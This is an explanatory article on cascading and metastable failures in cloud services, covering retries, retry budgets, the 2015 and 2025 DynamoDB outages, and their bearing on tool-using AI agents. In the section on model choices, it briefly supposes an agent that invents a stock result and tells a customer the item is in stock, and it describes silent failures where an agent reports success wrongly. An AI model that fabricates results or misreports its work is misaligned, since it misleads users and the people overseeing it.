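# Cascading failures in cloud software and what they imply for AI agents that use tools

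## How failures spread between services, and how a tool-using agent works

A cascading failure spreads because each part that fails makes others more likely to fail. Large computer systems are prone to this. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, describes the usual pattern, in which one server fails from overload, its work moves to the remaining servers, and the extra work makes them more likely to fail too. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing to other companies, publish accounts of their worst outages, so the public record is fairly detailed.

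In a tool-using agent, a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools or APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), reads the results and continues. Agents send requests to the same databases and payment systems as other software, so a cascading failure can affect them, and they can also contribute to one.

### A shop and its services

When a customer of an online shop presses "buy", the checkout program sends a request to each of three services, which handle login, stock and payment. Checkout is the client, the program that sends the requests. Each service runs on many identical servers, and a load balancer distributes the requests among them. If any of the three services stops responding, checkout stops too, unless someone has planned for that failure.

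A service that hangs can do more damage than one that fails at once, because the client holds memory and worker threads while it waits. So clients set a timeout, the longest they will wait for a reply. In an example from Google, a service with 1,000 worker threads receives 1,000 requests a second, each normally taking a tenth of a second. If 5% of requests never finish and the timeout is 100 seconds, those requests alone would need 5,000 threads, and about 80% of all requests would fail. But with a very short timeout, even a slight slowdown makes healthy calls look like failures. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library, Amazon's engineers pick a tolerable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of calls finish.

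When requests arrive faster than the servers can handle them, the extra requests wait in a queue. A queue smooths out short bursts, but a long one mostly adds delay. In Google's example, a request that needs 100 milliseconds of processing takes 1.1 seconds in total when the queue is full and ten times the size of the thread pool.

Retrying a failed call is risky when the call makes a payment. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, Leach's article for the payments company Stripe, lists three ways a call can go wrong: the connection never forms, the service fails midway, or the charge succeeds but the connection breaks before the reply gets back. A plain retry is clearly safe only in the first case. In the other two, checkout cannot determine whether the charge went through, so a retry may charge the customer twice.

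The remedy is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the receiver recognise a repeat and act only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company saves the first result for each key, success or failure, and returns it to any repeat. If the repeat's details differ from the original's, Stripe returns an error. Keys can expire after 24 hours, and a repeat sent after its key expires counts as a new request.

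Retries also cost the receiver something. The Amazon engineers call them "selfish": the client takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. With rare, random faults this works well. When the fault is overload, every retry adds to it, and a surge of repeated requests from clients whose earlier requests failed has its own name, a retry storm. Engineers have several ways to hold retries down:

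- Backoff means waiting longer before each retry, and jitter adds a random element so that clients do not all come back at the same moment.
- A retry budget caps retries as a share of all requests. Google suggests a cruder version, a flat limit such as 60 retries a minute for each process, after which requests simply fail.
- A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service for a time. In AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* an order service calls a payment service; once timeouts pass a threshold the breaker returns an immediate failure, and it tests the payment service now and then until a call succeeds.

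AWS recommends circuit breakers to customers, but the Amazon Builders' Library article warns that they add a second mode of behaviour that is hard to test and can lengthen recovery considerably. The article favours a local allowance of retry tokens, which AWS built into its client software in 2016.

To avoid sending traffic to broken servers, the load balancer relies on health checks, which are automatic tests that decide whether a server should receive traffic. Failover then moves traffic or work from a failing component to a spare or healthy one. Both health checks and failover can spread a fault. In an example from Google, a cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second until a second cluster fails and its traffic raises the load to 1,200. This overloads the surviving cluster, and the number of requests it handles successfully drops well below the original 1,000 a second. Overloaded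 servers may also answer their health checks too late, so the load balancer removes them, which puts more load on the rest. This is an automation loop, in which automation acts on a signal that its own actions change. According to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*, if every server fails its check, the load balancer ignores the results and sends traffic to all of them.

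AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes a service's control plane, the systems that configure and manage it, from its data plane, which does its main work. For the shop, charging a card is a data plane task, and adding ten payment servers is a control plane task. AWS deliberately keeps data planes simpler and says control planes are statistically more likely to fail, so a recovery plan that starts with adding servers depends on the less reliable of the two.

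The control plane also affects the blast radius, meaning how much of a system one fault or action can damage. If one payment server breaks, only a fraction of purchases fail, but if the control plane sends a bad setting to every payment server, all purchases fail, and spare servers with the same setting don't help. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which many components fail together because they share a cause, such as the same software, data or model. The shared cause may also be a hidden dependency, where one system relies on another in a way that operators did not know about or had not planned for. During an outage of its storage service S3 in February 2017, AWS could not update its public status page for about two hours because the console that staff used to edit the page depended on S3.

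### The trigger and what keeps the failure going

Suppose a network fault cuts the shop's checkout off from the payment service for a minute. This fault is the trigger, the event that starts an outage. By the time the network recovers, requests have piled up in the payment queue. When a server reaches a request, checkout has already timed out and sent another, but the server completes the old one anyway. Brooker (2021) draws on experience as an AWS engineer to describe this state in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*. The servers do plenty of work, but none of it is useful because no client is still waiting for the answer. The feedback that keeps a system failing after the trigger has gone is called the sustaining effect. An overload that persists this way until someone cuts the load or resets the system is called a metastable failure.

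Effects other than retries can also keep a failure going. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most servers are down or restarting and the few healthy ones take the full load. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second for the service to recover.

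*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, argues that the cause of a metastable failure is the loop that sustains it rather than the trigger, because many different triggers can lead to the same failed state. Brooker agrees, since a team that fixes only the trigger stays exposed to the next one. Brooker also points out that ordinary good practice can create the loop. Adding retries lowers the everyday error rate, so a team that reviews that rate each week will tend to add more of them, and each addition makes a small outage more likely to turn into a retry storm.

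Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, think even this explanation focuses too much on symptoms. They locate the fault in the interactions between components, where each one responds to a shock by stabilizing itself and destabilizes another in the process. Their simulated server could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. It recovered from one surge, but after a worse one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30. In their model, serving original requests before retries can prevent the collapse without the delay that backoff adds. Their account fits the shop well, because retrying is sensible from checkout's side and the problem is visible only when checkout and the payment service are examined together.

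### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. A tool call is a single request by an agent to outside software, such as a database query or a command. If the model requests one, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, Codex condenses the history once it passes a length threshold.

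In the shop, such an agent might be instructed to find out why an order has not shipped and to fix the problem. It looks up the order, then queries the stock service, but the query times out. The harness adds the error to the prompt as text, where the stock figure would have gone, and the model picks the next step.

Designers want errors to reach the model. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a change to that standard, has tools return errors about badly formed input so that they appear in the model's context. The model can then correct the input and call the tool again without human help.

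The end of the loop is checked less than the middle. A turn ends when the model writes a message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The basic loop doesn't compare that message with the files on disk. If the message is wrong, the result is a silent failure, meaning a failure that is reported or passed on as a success.

The harness can limit the damage from a bad call, but only for the tools it controls. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. External tools that users connect have to enforce their own limits.

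### Fixed rules and model choices

Ordinary software follows preset rules when a call fails. According to AWS's documentation, one of its client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to call its services, automatically retries only errors that are plausibly temporary, such as a dropped connection or a timeout. The default mode described in AWS's *Retry behavior* uses exponential backoff with jitter, varies the delay by type of error and limits retries with a quota. An engineer can read these rules before an outage and work out the most traffic they could produce.

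The shop's agent has more options when the stock query times out. It may send the query again, or try another route, perhaps a supplier's website or a direct query to the stock database. It may give up and report the problem. Or it may invent a result and tell the customer that the item is in stock. Its choice depends on the model and the text in front of it, so nobody can determine it by reading a configuration file. This freedom is useful because a model can repair a malformed request, while a fixed rule can only repeat or abandon it.

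The contrast is less clear in practice because agents usually call services through ordinary client libraries. A library may automatically try a call several times before the model sees a timeout, and if the model tries again, it starts another round of attempts. Developers can also program the harness to enforce a hard limit on repeated calls.

Idempotency keys protect an agent less well than they protect a checkout program. They work when the retry is an exact copy of the original request. An agent that changes the amount or the wording after an ambiguous timeout will get an error from Stripe if it reuses the old key, and may create a second charge if it uses a new one.

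Codex reaches its model through a web request at each step of the loop, so the model is another remote service that can slow down or fail. Agents that share a model share that risk, and they may also respond to errors in similar ways, so their failures can be correlated even if they never communicate.

### Post-incident reports as evidence

Most of what outsiders know about cloud outages comes from the companies that had them. After a failure, the provider's staff reconstruct what happened, and the company publishes an account for its customers. AWS (2011) said its account of a serious outage that April was meant to share the details of the failure and how the company would improve the service.

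AWS has a written policy of publishing such a report, which it calls a Post-Event Summary, when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets at least one further condition. The issue must involve the failure of a significant percentage of control plane API calls, affect a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure, resources or APIs, or result from total power failure or significant network failure. Each summary describes the scope of the impact, the contributing factors and the actions taken, and stays online for at least five years. AWS lists 18 summaries between April 2011 and October 2025, slightly more than one a year.

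AWS alone judges what counts as "significant", and smaller outages fall outside the rule. Data Center Knowledge reported that some customers who lost service in one of AWS's data centre zones still had no published cause 30 days later. A spokesperson said the company does not publish summaries for every event. The *Financial Times* made public a December 2025 interruption, which it blamed on AI. Amazon said misconfigured access controls were to blame and called the event "extremely limited", affecting one service in one of 39 regions. The published summaries do not include it. The rule also excludes near misses, where engineers caught a fault before customers noticed, although these would show which safeguards work.

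Outside pressure has some influence on what cloud providers publish about outages. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Handling a Regional Outage*, which compares the responses of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, says it contributed to AWS publishing an account of its outage.

The rule also omits customers' losses and the provider's liability for them. AWS apologised in its report on the October 2025 outage, but the estimate of up to $581 million in insured losses came from the risk analytics firm CyberCube, according to CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’*. A company that wants to keep its customers and may face claims has reasons to choose its words carefully. Customers can check the published times against their own records, but they have no comparable way to check the account of what went wrong inside the provider's systems.

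These reports are therefore much stronger evidence of how outages unfold than of how often each kind occurs. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for overloads that continued after their triggers were gone. The reports followed no common format and often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their own judgement. They marked several cases as only plausible because the description did not make clear whether a sustaining effect was present.

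## Amazon DynamoDB, 2015: retries that kept an overload going

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to customers and uses in many of its own services. Early on Sunday, 20 September 2015, a brief network fault set off an outage in AWS's US-East region that lasted almost five hours. *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) names Netflix among the affected customers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* shows how DynamoDB stayed down after the fault ended, until engineers intervened.

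### How the overload built up

DynamoDB splits each customer's table into partitions and spreads them over many storage servers. A separate metadata service keeps a list of the partitions each server holds, which AWS calls the server's membership. Storage servers request their lists at regular intervals, and again after a restart or a network fault. A server that doesn't receive its list in time stops accepting customers' requests and retries. For a single server this is a sensible precaution, since it may no longer hold the right data.

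In the months before the outage, many customers adopted a new feature, Global Secondary Indexes, which let them look up data by alternative keys. Each index has its own partitions and a table can have several indexes, so a large table's share of the membership lists could quickly double or triple. Longer lists took longer to prepare, and for some servers the time came close to the limit. AWS did not monitor list size in detail and had not given the metadata service enough capacity for the heavier requests.

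At 2:19am Pacific time, the network fault cut off some of the storage servers. They then all requested their lists at once. The metadata service slowed down, replies missed the time limit, and the servers took themselves out of service and retried. This load also delayed replies to routine requests from storage servers that the fault had not touched, and many of those took themselves out of service too. By 2:37am the error rate for customers was higher than at any time in the previous three years, and it settled at about 55%.

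The error rate stayed below 100% because many requests for lists still succeeded. But each server soon had to renew its list, and if the renewal failed, the server dropped out again. Servers kept returning and dropping out, and their retries kept the metadata service overloaded.

Engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too overloaded to process the administrative requests this required. After several failed attempts, they decided at 5:06am to pause requests to the service. Retries fell, the administrative requests went through, and the engineers added capacity before letting traffic back in. By 7:10am most customers could work normally.

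The pause had side effects. AWS's message queue service, SQS, stores information about its queues in DynamoDB and keeps a temporary copy. Its error rate was only slightly elevated early in the outage, but rose sharply once engineers cut off DynamoDB's traffic and SQS could not refresh the copy. Auto Scaling, which starts and stops customers' servers as demand changes, built up a backlog that took until 10:52am to clear. Customers logging in to the AWS console waited tens of seconds for a DynamoDB call that the login didn't need, because the call had a very long timeout.

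AWS increased the metadata service's capacity, began to monitor list sizes, made storage servers send requests less often and allowed more time for each request. It also planned to split the metadata service into many copies, each serving some of the storage servers, so that a failure would affect fewer of them. The fixes do not include a cap on retries, though sending requests less often also limits load. DynamoDB failed in the same region again in October 2025, after an automation error.

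### How layers multiply retries

The 2015 loop involved one kind of client calling one service. Most requests in large systems pass through several layers, and retries at each layer multiply. In an example from Google, code in a user's browser calls a frontend, which calls a backend, which calls a database. Each caller makes up to four attempts for each request it receives, so if the database is failing, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on it. In the Amazon Builders' Library article's example, three tries at each of five layers multiply the load by 243.

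These worst cases occur only when nearly everything fails, which is when the database is least able to handle extra work. Amazon generally retries at a single point. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends retrying at the layer directly above the one rejecting requests. If that layer's retries also fail, it returns an error indicating that the callers above should not retry.

### A worked example

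Even a single layer of retries can sustain an overload. Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and users make 700 new ones, the same figures Huang and colleagues use in slides for their 2022 paper. The client may retry each request up to three times. Background work cuts the capacity to 600, clients start to retry, and the load rises to 1,400. The load is still 1,400 when capacity returns to 1,000, so the service stays overloaded.

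Whether the service recovers depends on how much useful work it does while overloaded. Assume first that overload halves its useful output to 500 requests a second, because servers spend half their effort on requests whose clients have given up. Let L be the total number of attempts a second and f the share of them that fail. Only 500 attempts succeed, so:

f = 1 − 500 / L

Every request produces a first attempt, a share f of requests produce a second, f² a third and f³ a fourth:

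L = 700 × (1 + f + f² + f³)

Both equations hold when L is about 1,860 and f is about 73%. The service then receives nearly twice the load it can handle, although users' original requests would take only 70% of its capacity. About 29% of those requests fail on all four attempts, and the rest succeed at a rate of 500 a second. The overload continues indefinitely.

If overload wasted no work, the service would still complete 1,000 useful requests a second. With only 700 new ones arriving, the pool of unanswered requests would shrink by at least 300 every second until the retries stopped, so the same clients with the same retry rule would do no lasting harm. In general, an overload like this can last only if useful output during the overload falls below demand. Retries keep the load high, and the service can't catch up because it wastes work. Google similarly notes that if rejecting each excess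 request takes a lot of work, retries alone may keep a service overloaded even after traffic has dropped below its normal limit.

A retry budget also breaks the loop, by limiting the load. If clients may add only one retry for every ten requests, the load cannot exceed 770, which is below the servers' capacity of 1,000. The servers can then work through their queue, so replies arrive in time again and the wasted work stops. Until then, some users get an error that a retry might have spared them.

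Without a budget, operators have to cut demand or add capacity to end the overload. When load just equals capacity, half of all attempts fail, so each request generates 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts. Demand therefore has to fall to about 530 a second before the overload clears, after which it can safely return to 700. Alternatively, capacity has to rise above 1,300 a second. The example assumes that overload halves useful output, whereas in a real service the waste varies with the length of the queue and the timeouts. But it shows why DynamoDB's engineers made progress only after they had cut the load.

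### Retry budgets in practice

Google limits each request to three attempts and lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When a data centre is rejecting most of its traffic, the first limit alone lets the number of requests grow to almost three times the original. With both limits, it grows to about 1.1 times the original.

Oliver (2016), in *Retry Budgets*, announced a looser default budget for Finagle, Twitter's library for calls between services. It allows retries of 20% of requests plus at least ten retries a second. The fixed minimum helps clients that send little traffic, but a thousand such clients could together send 10,000 retries a second, however few ordinary requests they make.

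AWS's client libraries limit retries by giving each client an allowance of 500 tokens. Each retry after a temporary error uses 14 tokens, and each request that succeeds on the first try returns one. In a complete outage, a client can make about 35 such retries before it has to stop. AWS calculates that the allowance starts to drain once more than about 22% of requests keep failing this way. These values belong to a 2026 revision that developers still have to switch on. Clients on different machines do not share an allowance, so if a company starts a thousand new clients during an outage, each one begins with all 500 tokens.

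Brooker (2022) compared a token allowance with circuit breakers. A circuit breaker adds no load at high failure rates but can flip between retrying and not retrying. The token allowance seems to do better at low failure rates, though it adds some load at high ones. His comparison leaves out overload, so it provides little evidence about which method would best stop a loop like DynamoDB's.

Newer proposals adjust the limit automatically. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a controller that turns off retries at a service once it has rejected more than 20% of requests for 30 seconds, then gradually turns them back on. In a test on a small demonstration application, this cut the peak number of server copies by a factor of nearly three, while services that were handling their load kept retries on almost all the time. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes a retry budget that changes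 with the failure rate and shrinks immediately when a downstream service signals stress. This budget has five settings to tune, while a fixed budget has one, and the paper acknowledges that teams with a fixed budget may not find the change worthwhile.

### The theory of metastable failures

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this pattern in general terms, drawing on failures at Facebook. It calls metastable failures "black swan events" because nothing in a system's past points to them and they are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. The DynamoDB outage fits this description well. AWS reported that the service's availability had been effectively 100% for three years, a record that would have given little warning of what happened when the lists grew.

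Huang and colleagues' framework has three states. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload without help. A vulnerable system also works normally, but a large enough trigger can cause the third state, a metastable failure. Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because they are cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can carry. Its replies time out, so nothing refills the cache, and the overload can persist even without retries.

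Brooker (2021) considers the paper important but thinks it overstates its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already know such problems well.

Huang and colleagues turned the distinction between stable and vulnerable into a formula. A system cannot suffer a metastable failure if its normal load stays below

C / (w₁ × w₂)

where C is its normal capacity, w₁ is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w₂ is the largest factor by which it can shrink the capacity. In the worked example the servers still process 1,000 attempts a second, useful or not, so w₂ is 1. With up to four attempts per request w₁ is 4, and the system is safe only below 250 requests a second. A 10% budget lowers w₁ to 1.1 and raises the safe limit to about 909. Normal demand of 700 lies between the two limits, which is why the budget makes the difference.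 With unlimited retries, no load is safe.

The formula is cautious because it covers the worst case; the example would recover at any demand below about 530. Staying under the formula's limit can be expensive, since a company that allows four attempts would have to leave three quarters of its capacity idle. But the spare capacity does protect the system. In one incident in the survey by Huang and colleagues, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered from a very large overload once the trigger was gone.

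### The survey and experiments

The researchers found 21 metastable failures among the more than 600 incident reports in that survey. One more from inside Twitter brought the total to 22 cases from 11 organizations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade were metastable, including DynamoDB's in 2015, and the researchers' table lists retries as a sustaining effect in all four. Retries sustained just over half of the public cases.

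The triggers were more varied. About 45% were unnoticed bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, and about 35% of incidents involved a spike in load. Many incidents had more than one trigger. For DynamoDB, the researchers list both a load spike and the network fault. Engineers recovered by cutting load in more than half the cases. The 21 cases are under 4% of the reports searched, but public reports don't reliably show how often such failures happen.

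The Twitter case did not depend on retries. During a load test, requests piled up in a core service and filled its memory. The program then spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that is no longer in use, and this slowed the requests further. Engineers cut the load to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only after a restart.

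Huang and colleagues also produced failures on purpose. They ran a database, MongoDB, on three servers and sent it about 6,200 requests a second, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. Then they briefly took processing power away from the main server:

| Processing power removed | Duration | Requests a second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | did not recover |
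| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients kept sending about 20,000 attempts a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. If the disturbance had been one second shorter, the system would have recovered. This small margin helps explain why a system can survive many network faults and then collapse after one that looks much the same. It is also a reason to use automatic limits, since no engineer can respond within a second.

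### Predicting the next failure

Work since 2025 has focused on finding vulnerable systems before they fail. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing theory, simulation and programs that imitate a service so that engineers can work out which conditions would make the service vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry policies make a retry storm possible. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, sketches a simpler model that can also predict whether a system has a metastable state.

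Tools that look only for retry storms will miss some failures. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, in which the number of active servers in a data centre swung up and down. The fault was in the program that manages the servers, and it does not match the usual signs of overload. They designed a replacement and proved that it would stabilise after a disturbance.

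### The same loop in a language model server

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a language model, and retries can keep the model's server overloaded, as they did DynamoDB's metadata service. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, tested this on a single GPU with vLLM, a program for serving language models. Requests arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. With four attempts per request, a load of 60% of capacity becomes 240%.

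With retries off, service with the main test model returned eight to nine minutes after the burst. The server delivered no replies to requests that arrived in the 12 minutes after the burst when retries were on. Service collapsed in this way with all three models tested. The traffic was synthetic, and the 120-second limit on a whole attempt is stricter than the default in OpenAI's Python client, which allows 600 seconds between pieces of a reply, but that client does retry twice by default.

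Cancelling abandoned work helped but did not restore service in any run, even though it removes the waste that sustains the overload in the worked example. With cancellation on, the server delivered only 13% to 38% of the requests that arrived after the burst. Detailed traces of one model suggest why. A retry typically waited in the queue for almost all of its 120 seconds and started to run less than half a second before its client gave up. The server then cancelled it, and the next retry joined the back of the queue. Requests that the server later cancelled accounted for 79% to 85% of its prompt-reading work.

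A 10% retry budget restored service on all three models, but many requests from the burst never got an answer. The researchers also tried coalescing, in which a program in front of the server recognises a retry and attaches it to the work already under way for the original request, much as a payment service does with an idempotency key. With coalescing, every request from the burst onward got an answer, though some answers were late. Coalescing stopped working when requests were cancelled immediately, because cancellation destroyed the work before the retry could attach to it. When the researchers delayed each cancellation by ten seconds, retries could attach again and service returned. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend keeping the original work alive long enough for the retry to find it if an agent needs the answer to finish its task.

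## Amazon's Virginia region, October 2025: an automation error and hidden dependencies

The 2015 outage began with a network fault. DynamoDB failed again in the same region late on 19 October 2025, this time because AWS's own automation deleted the addresses that other programs use to reach the service. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the wider outage lasted more than fourteen hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites went down.

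AWS published its own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three days later. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, then explained the original fault in more detail at the company's re:Invent conference. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### How an old plan replaced a new one

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates the name of a service into the numerical address of a machine. In each region, DynamoDB's name leads to hundreds of load balancers. AWS constantly changes the DNS records as it adds capacity or steers traffic away from faulty equipment, and it automates nearly all of these changes.

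A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan specifying which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applies each plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs one Enactor in each of three availability zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail independently. All three do the same work, so DNS stays up to date even if one or two break.

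Each Enactor locks a DNS name before updating it, so that no two change the same records at once. Howard said that other AWS teams usually store such locks in DynamoDB. His team needs the Enactors most when DynamoDB is down, so it keeps the locks in Route 53 instead. An Enactor that finds a name locked backs off and tries again later. Normally the three Enactors fail to get a lock about equally often, but that night one of them failed several times in a row. Backing off protects an overloaded service, but here each delay also put that Enactor further behind and made its information older.

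Meanwhile the Planner kept producing new plans. The fault then unfolded in four steps, shown here with plan numbers like those Howard made up for his slides:

1. The slow Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use. It is, so the Enactor starts to apply it, one DNS name after another, and keeps having to wait for locks.
2. A second Enactor applies plan 145 to every name. It then starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
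3. The slow Enactor finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main regional name and puts plan 110 in place of the newer plan. It does not repeat its check.
4. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old, although it is now the plan in use.

From 11:48pm Pacific time, DNS queries for DynamoDB's address in Virginia returned neither an address nor an error, so clients could not open new connections to the service.

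AWS had expected an older plan to overwrite a newer one occasionally, which is normally harmless because the next plan corrects it. Howard thought that even after the deletion, the outage would have been large but short if the Enactors had been able to install another plan. A safeguard stopped them. Each update also changes a rollback record, which points to the previously active plan so that operators can return to it quickly, and Route 53 makes both changes or neither. Every update failed because the previously active plan no longer existed and the Enactor's code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. All three Enactors ran the same code, so the spare ones did not help, and people had to repair the records.

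### Why nobody caught the flaw

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. The lock didn't prevent the error because the slow Enactor held the lock when it wrote the old plan. The Enactor needed to compare the plans again at that moment. An AI agent that reads a record and changes it several tool calls later has the same gap between check and action.

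Two engineers outside the DynamoDB team reproduced the race from AWS's description. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) used a program that tries every possible order of steps in a simplified system with one Planner and two Enactors. It found an order in which the clean-up deletes the active plan, and this no longer happened once Younas made the critical steps indivisible. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a similar exercise. The first version of that model treated all of an Enactor's work as a single action, which made the race impossible. A later version split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, and the race appeared. Neither model used AWS's code. They show that the sequence AWS published is possible under the rules it described, but AWS's account is still the only evidence that it happened.

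Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a flaw. Howard said a test could run a million times without producing the order of events that caused the failure. AWS has formal models of many parts of DynamoDB but had none of this one. It built one after the outage and found that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race, so modeling the system when it was new would not have revealed the problem.

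The team had Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, compare the code with the design to find where the code had drifted. It found the differences that mattered, along with some that were only simplifications in the model. It was less reliable when asked to reconstruct the outage from the logs. It identified as the cause a failure that happened about a minute after DynamoDB had gone down, which the engineers recognised as an effect. Its answer still helped them find the relevant part of the logs.

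Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms involved in the outage, all of which exist to make DynamoDB more reliable: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Each was designed to handle a particular failure, but the outage came from a combination that nobody had anticipated.

Gupta (2025), who teaches distributed systems, is less forgiving in *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, and blames engineers for assuming that a program will run fast enough to need no protection from other programs, an error that introductory courses warn against. This criticism fits the single freshness check but is too harsh on the system as a whole, which had locks and began with a sound design. Gupta also calls the Enactors "agents" without the machine learning, and asks whether more automation is shifting the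 causes of outages from human error to programs.

### Restoring the addresses by hand

Engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage at 12:38am, 50 minutes after the failure. The team responsible had received hundreds of alarms, and it took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Howard warned against the usual habit of adding another alarm after each incident, because in a large outage the alarms make one another harder to find. The plans also had long random identifiers, which are fine for software but were hard for tired people to compare in the middle of the night.

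The team had rehearsed for stalled automation, but many of the team's repair tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. Engineers therefore repaired some internal tools first, and by 1:15am they had used temporary measures to reconnect some of AWS's own services to DynamoDB. They restored all the DNS information at 2:25am.

Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes. DNS servers store recent answers for reuse, and they often keep a "no address" answer longer than a real one. This caching normally hides brief faults, but here it slightly prolonged the outage. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could use those throughout, although the copies fell out of sync with Virginia.

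The same race could have struck any other region, so AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide, finishing at 5:38am.

### Congestive collapse of the lease manager

By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. A system called the DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that run these virtual servers. It holds a temporary lease on each machine, which it must renew every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. These checks began failing at 11:48pm, and the leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours.

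Virtual servers that were already running kept running normally. But EC2 doesn't start new ones on a machine without a lease, so customers who tried to start one got an "insufficient capacity" error even though the machines were there.

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25am, the lease manager began to re-establish leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. The manager kept retrying but made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, since the overload outlasted the loss of DynamoDB and ended only when engineers cut the load and reset the system.

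Within days of the outage, Aleksey Charapko, a computer scientist whose group studies such failures, said he would not be surprised if it was at least partly metastable (Payette, 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*).

AWS had no established procedure for recovering the lease manager. Engineers tried several measures, cautiously, because a mistake could have made things worse. At 4:14am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected hosts of the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, processing sped up, and by 5:28am every machine had a lease again. Engineers spent nearly two of those three hours finding a remedy that worked.

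The return of the leases overloaded Network Manager, the system that distributes the network settings a new virtual server needs before it can communicate. Changes had piled up while the lease manager was stuck, and at 5:28am they began to arrive together. By 6:21am Network Manager was falling behind. Customers could start servers again, but the new ones had no working network connection. Engineers reduced the load, and delays returned to normal at 10:36am.

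In both cases, one system's recovery caused trouble in the next. The lease manager could do little while DynamoDB was down, so work accumulated, and the surge came only after the repair. A team watching for falling error rates could easily mistake the repair for the end of the outage.

### Health checks that removed working capacity

The late network settings also disrupted AWS's Network Load Balancer. Its health-check system started using new virtual servers before their settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment they tested was fine. As results alternated between fail and pass, the system repeatedly removed the equipment's address from DNS and then restored it.

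All this switching increased the load on the health-check system until the checks ran late. The delays triggered automatic failover between availability zones. For load balancers that covered several zones, failover took working capacity out of service, and applications with too little capacity left for their traffic had connection errors. The automation had formed a loop in which the checks caused changes, the changes slowed the checks, and the system treated slow checks as a sign of broken servers.

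AWS documents a rule for its Application Load Balancer that disregards health checks when every server fails them. Such a rule offers little protection against the intermittent failures here, because the checks kept passing some of the time.

Monitoring alerted engineers at 6:52am. At 9:36am they turned off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back into use and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09pm, after EC2 had recovered. In the meantime, if a zone had really failed, someone would have had to move the traffic manually, but this was a smaller risk than leaving failover on while the checks were unreliable.

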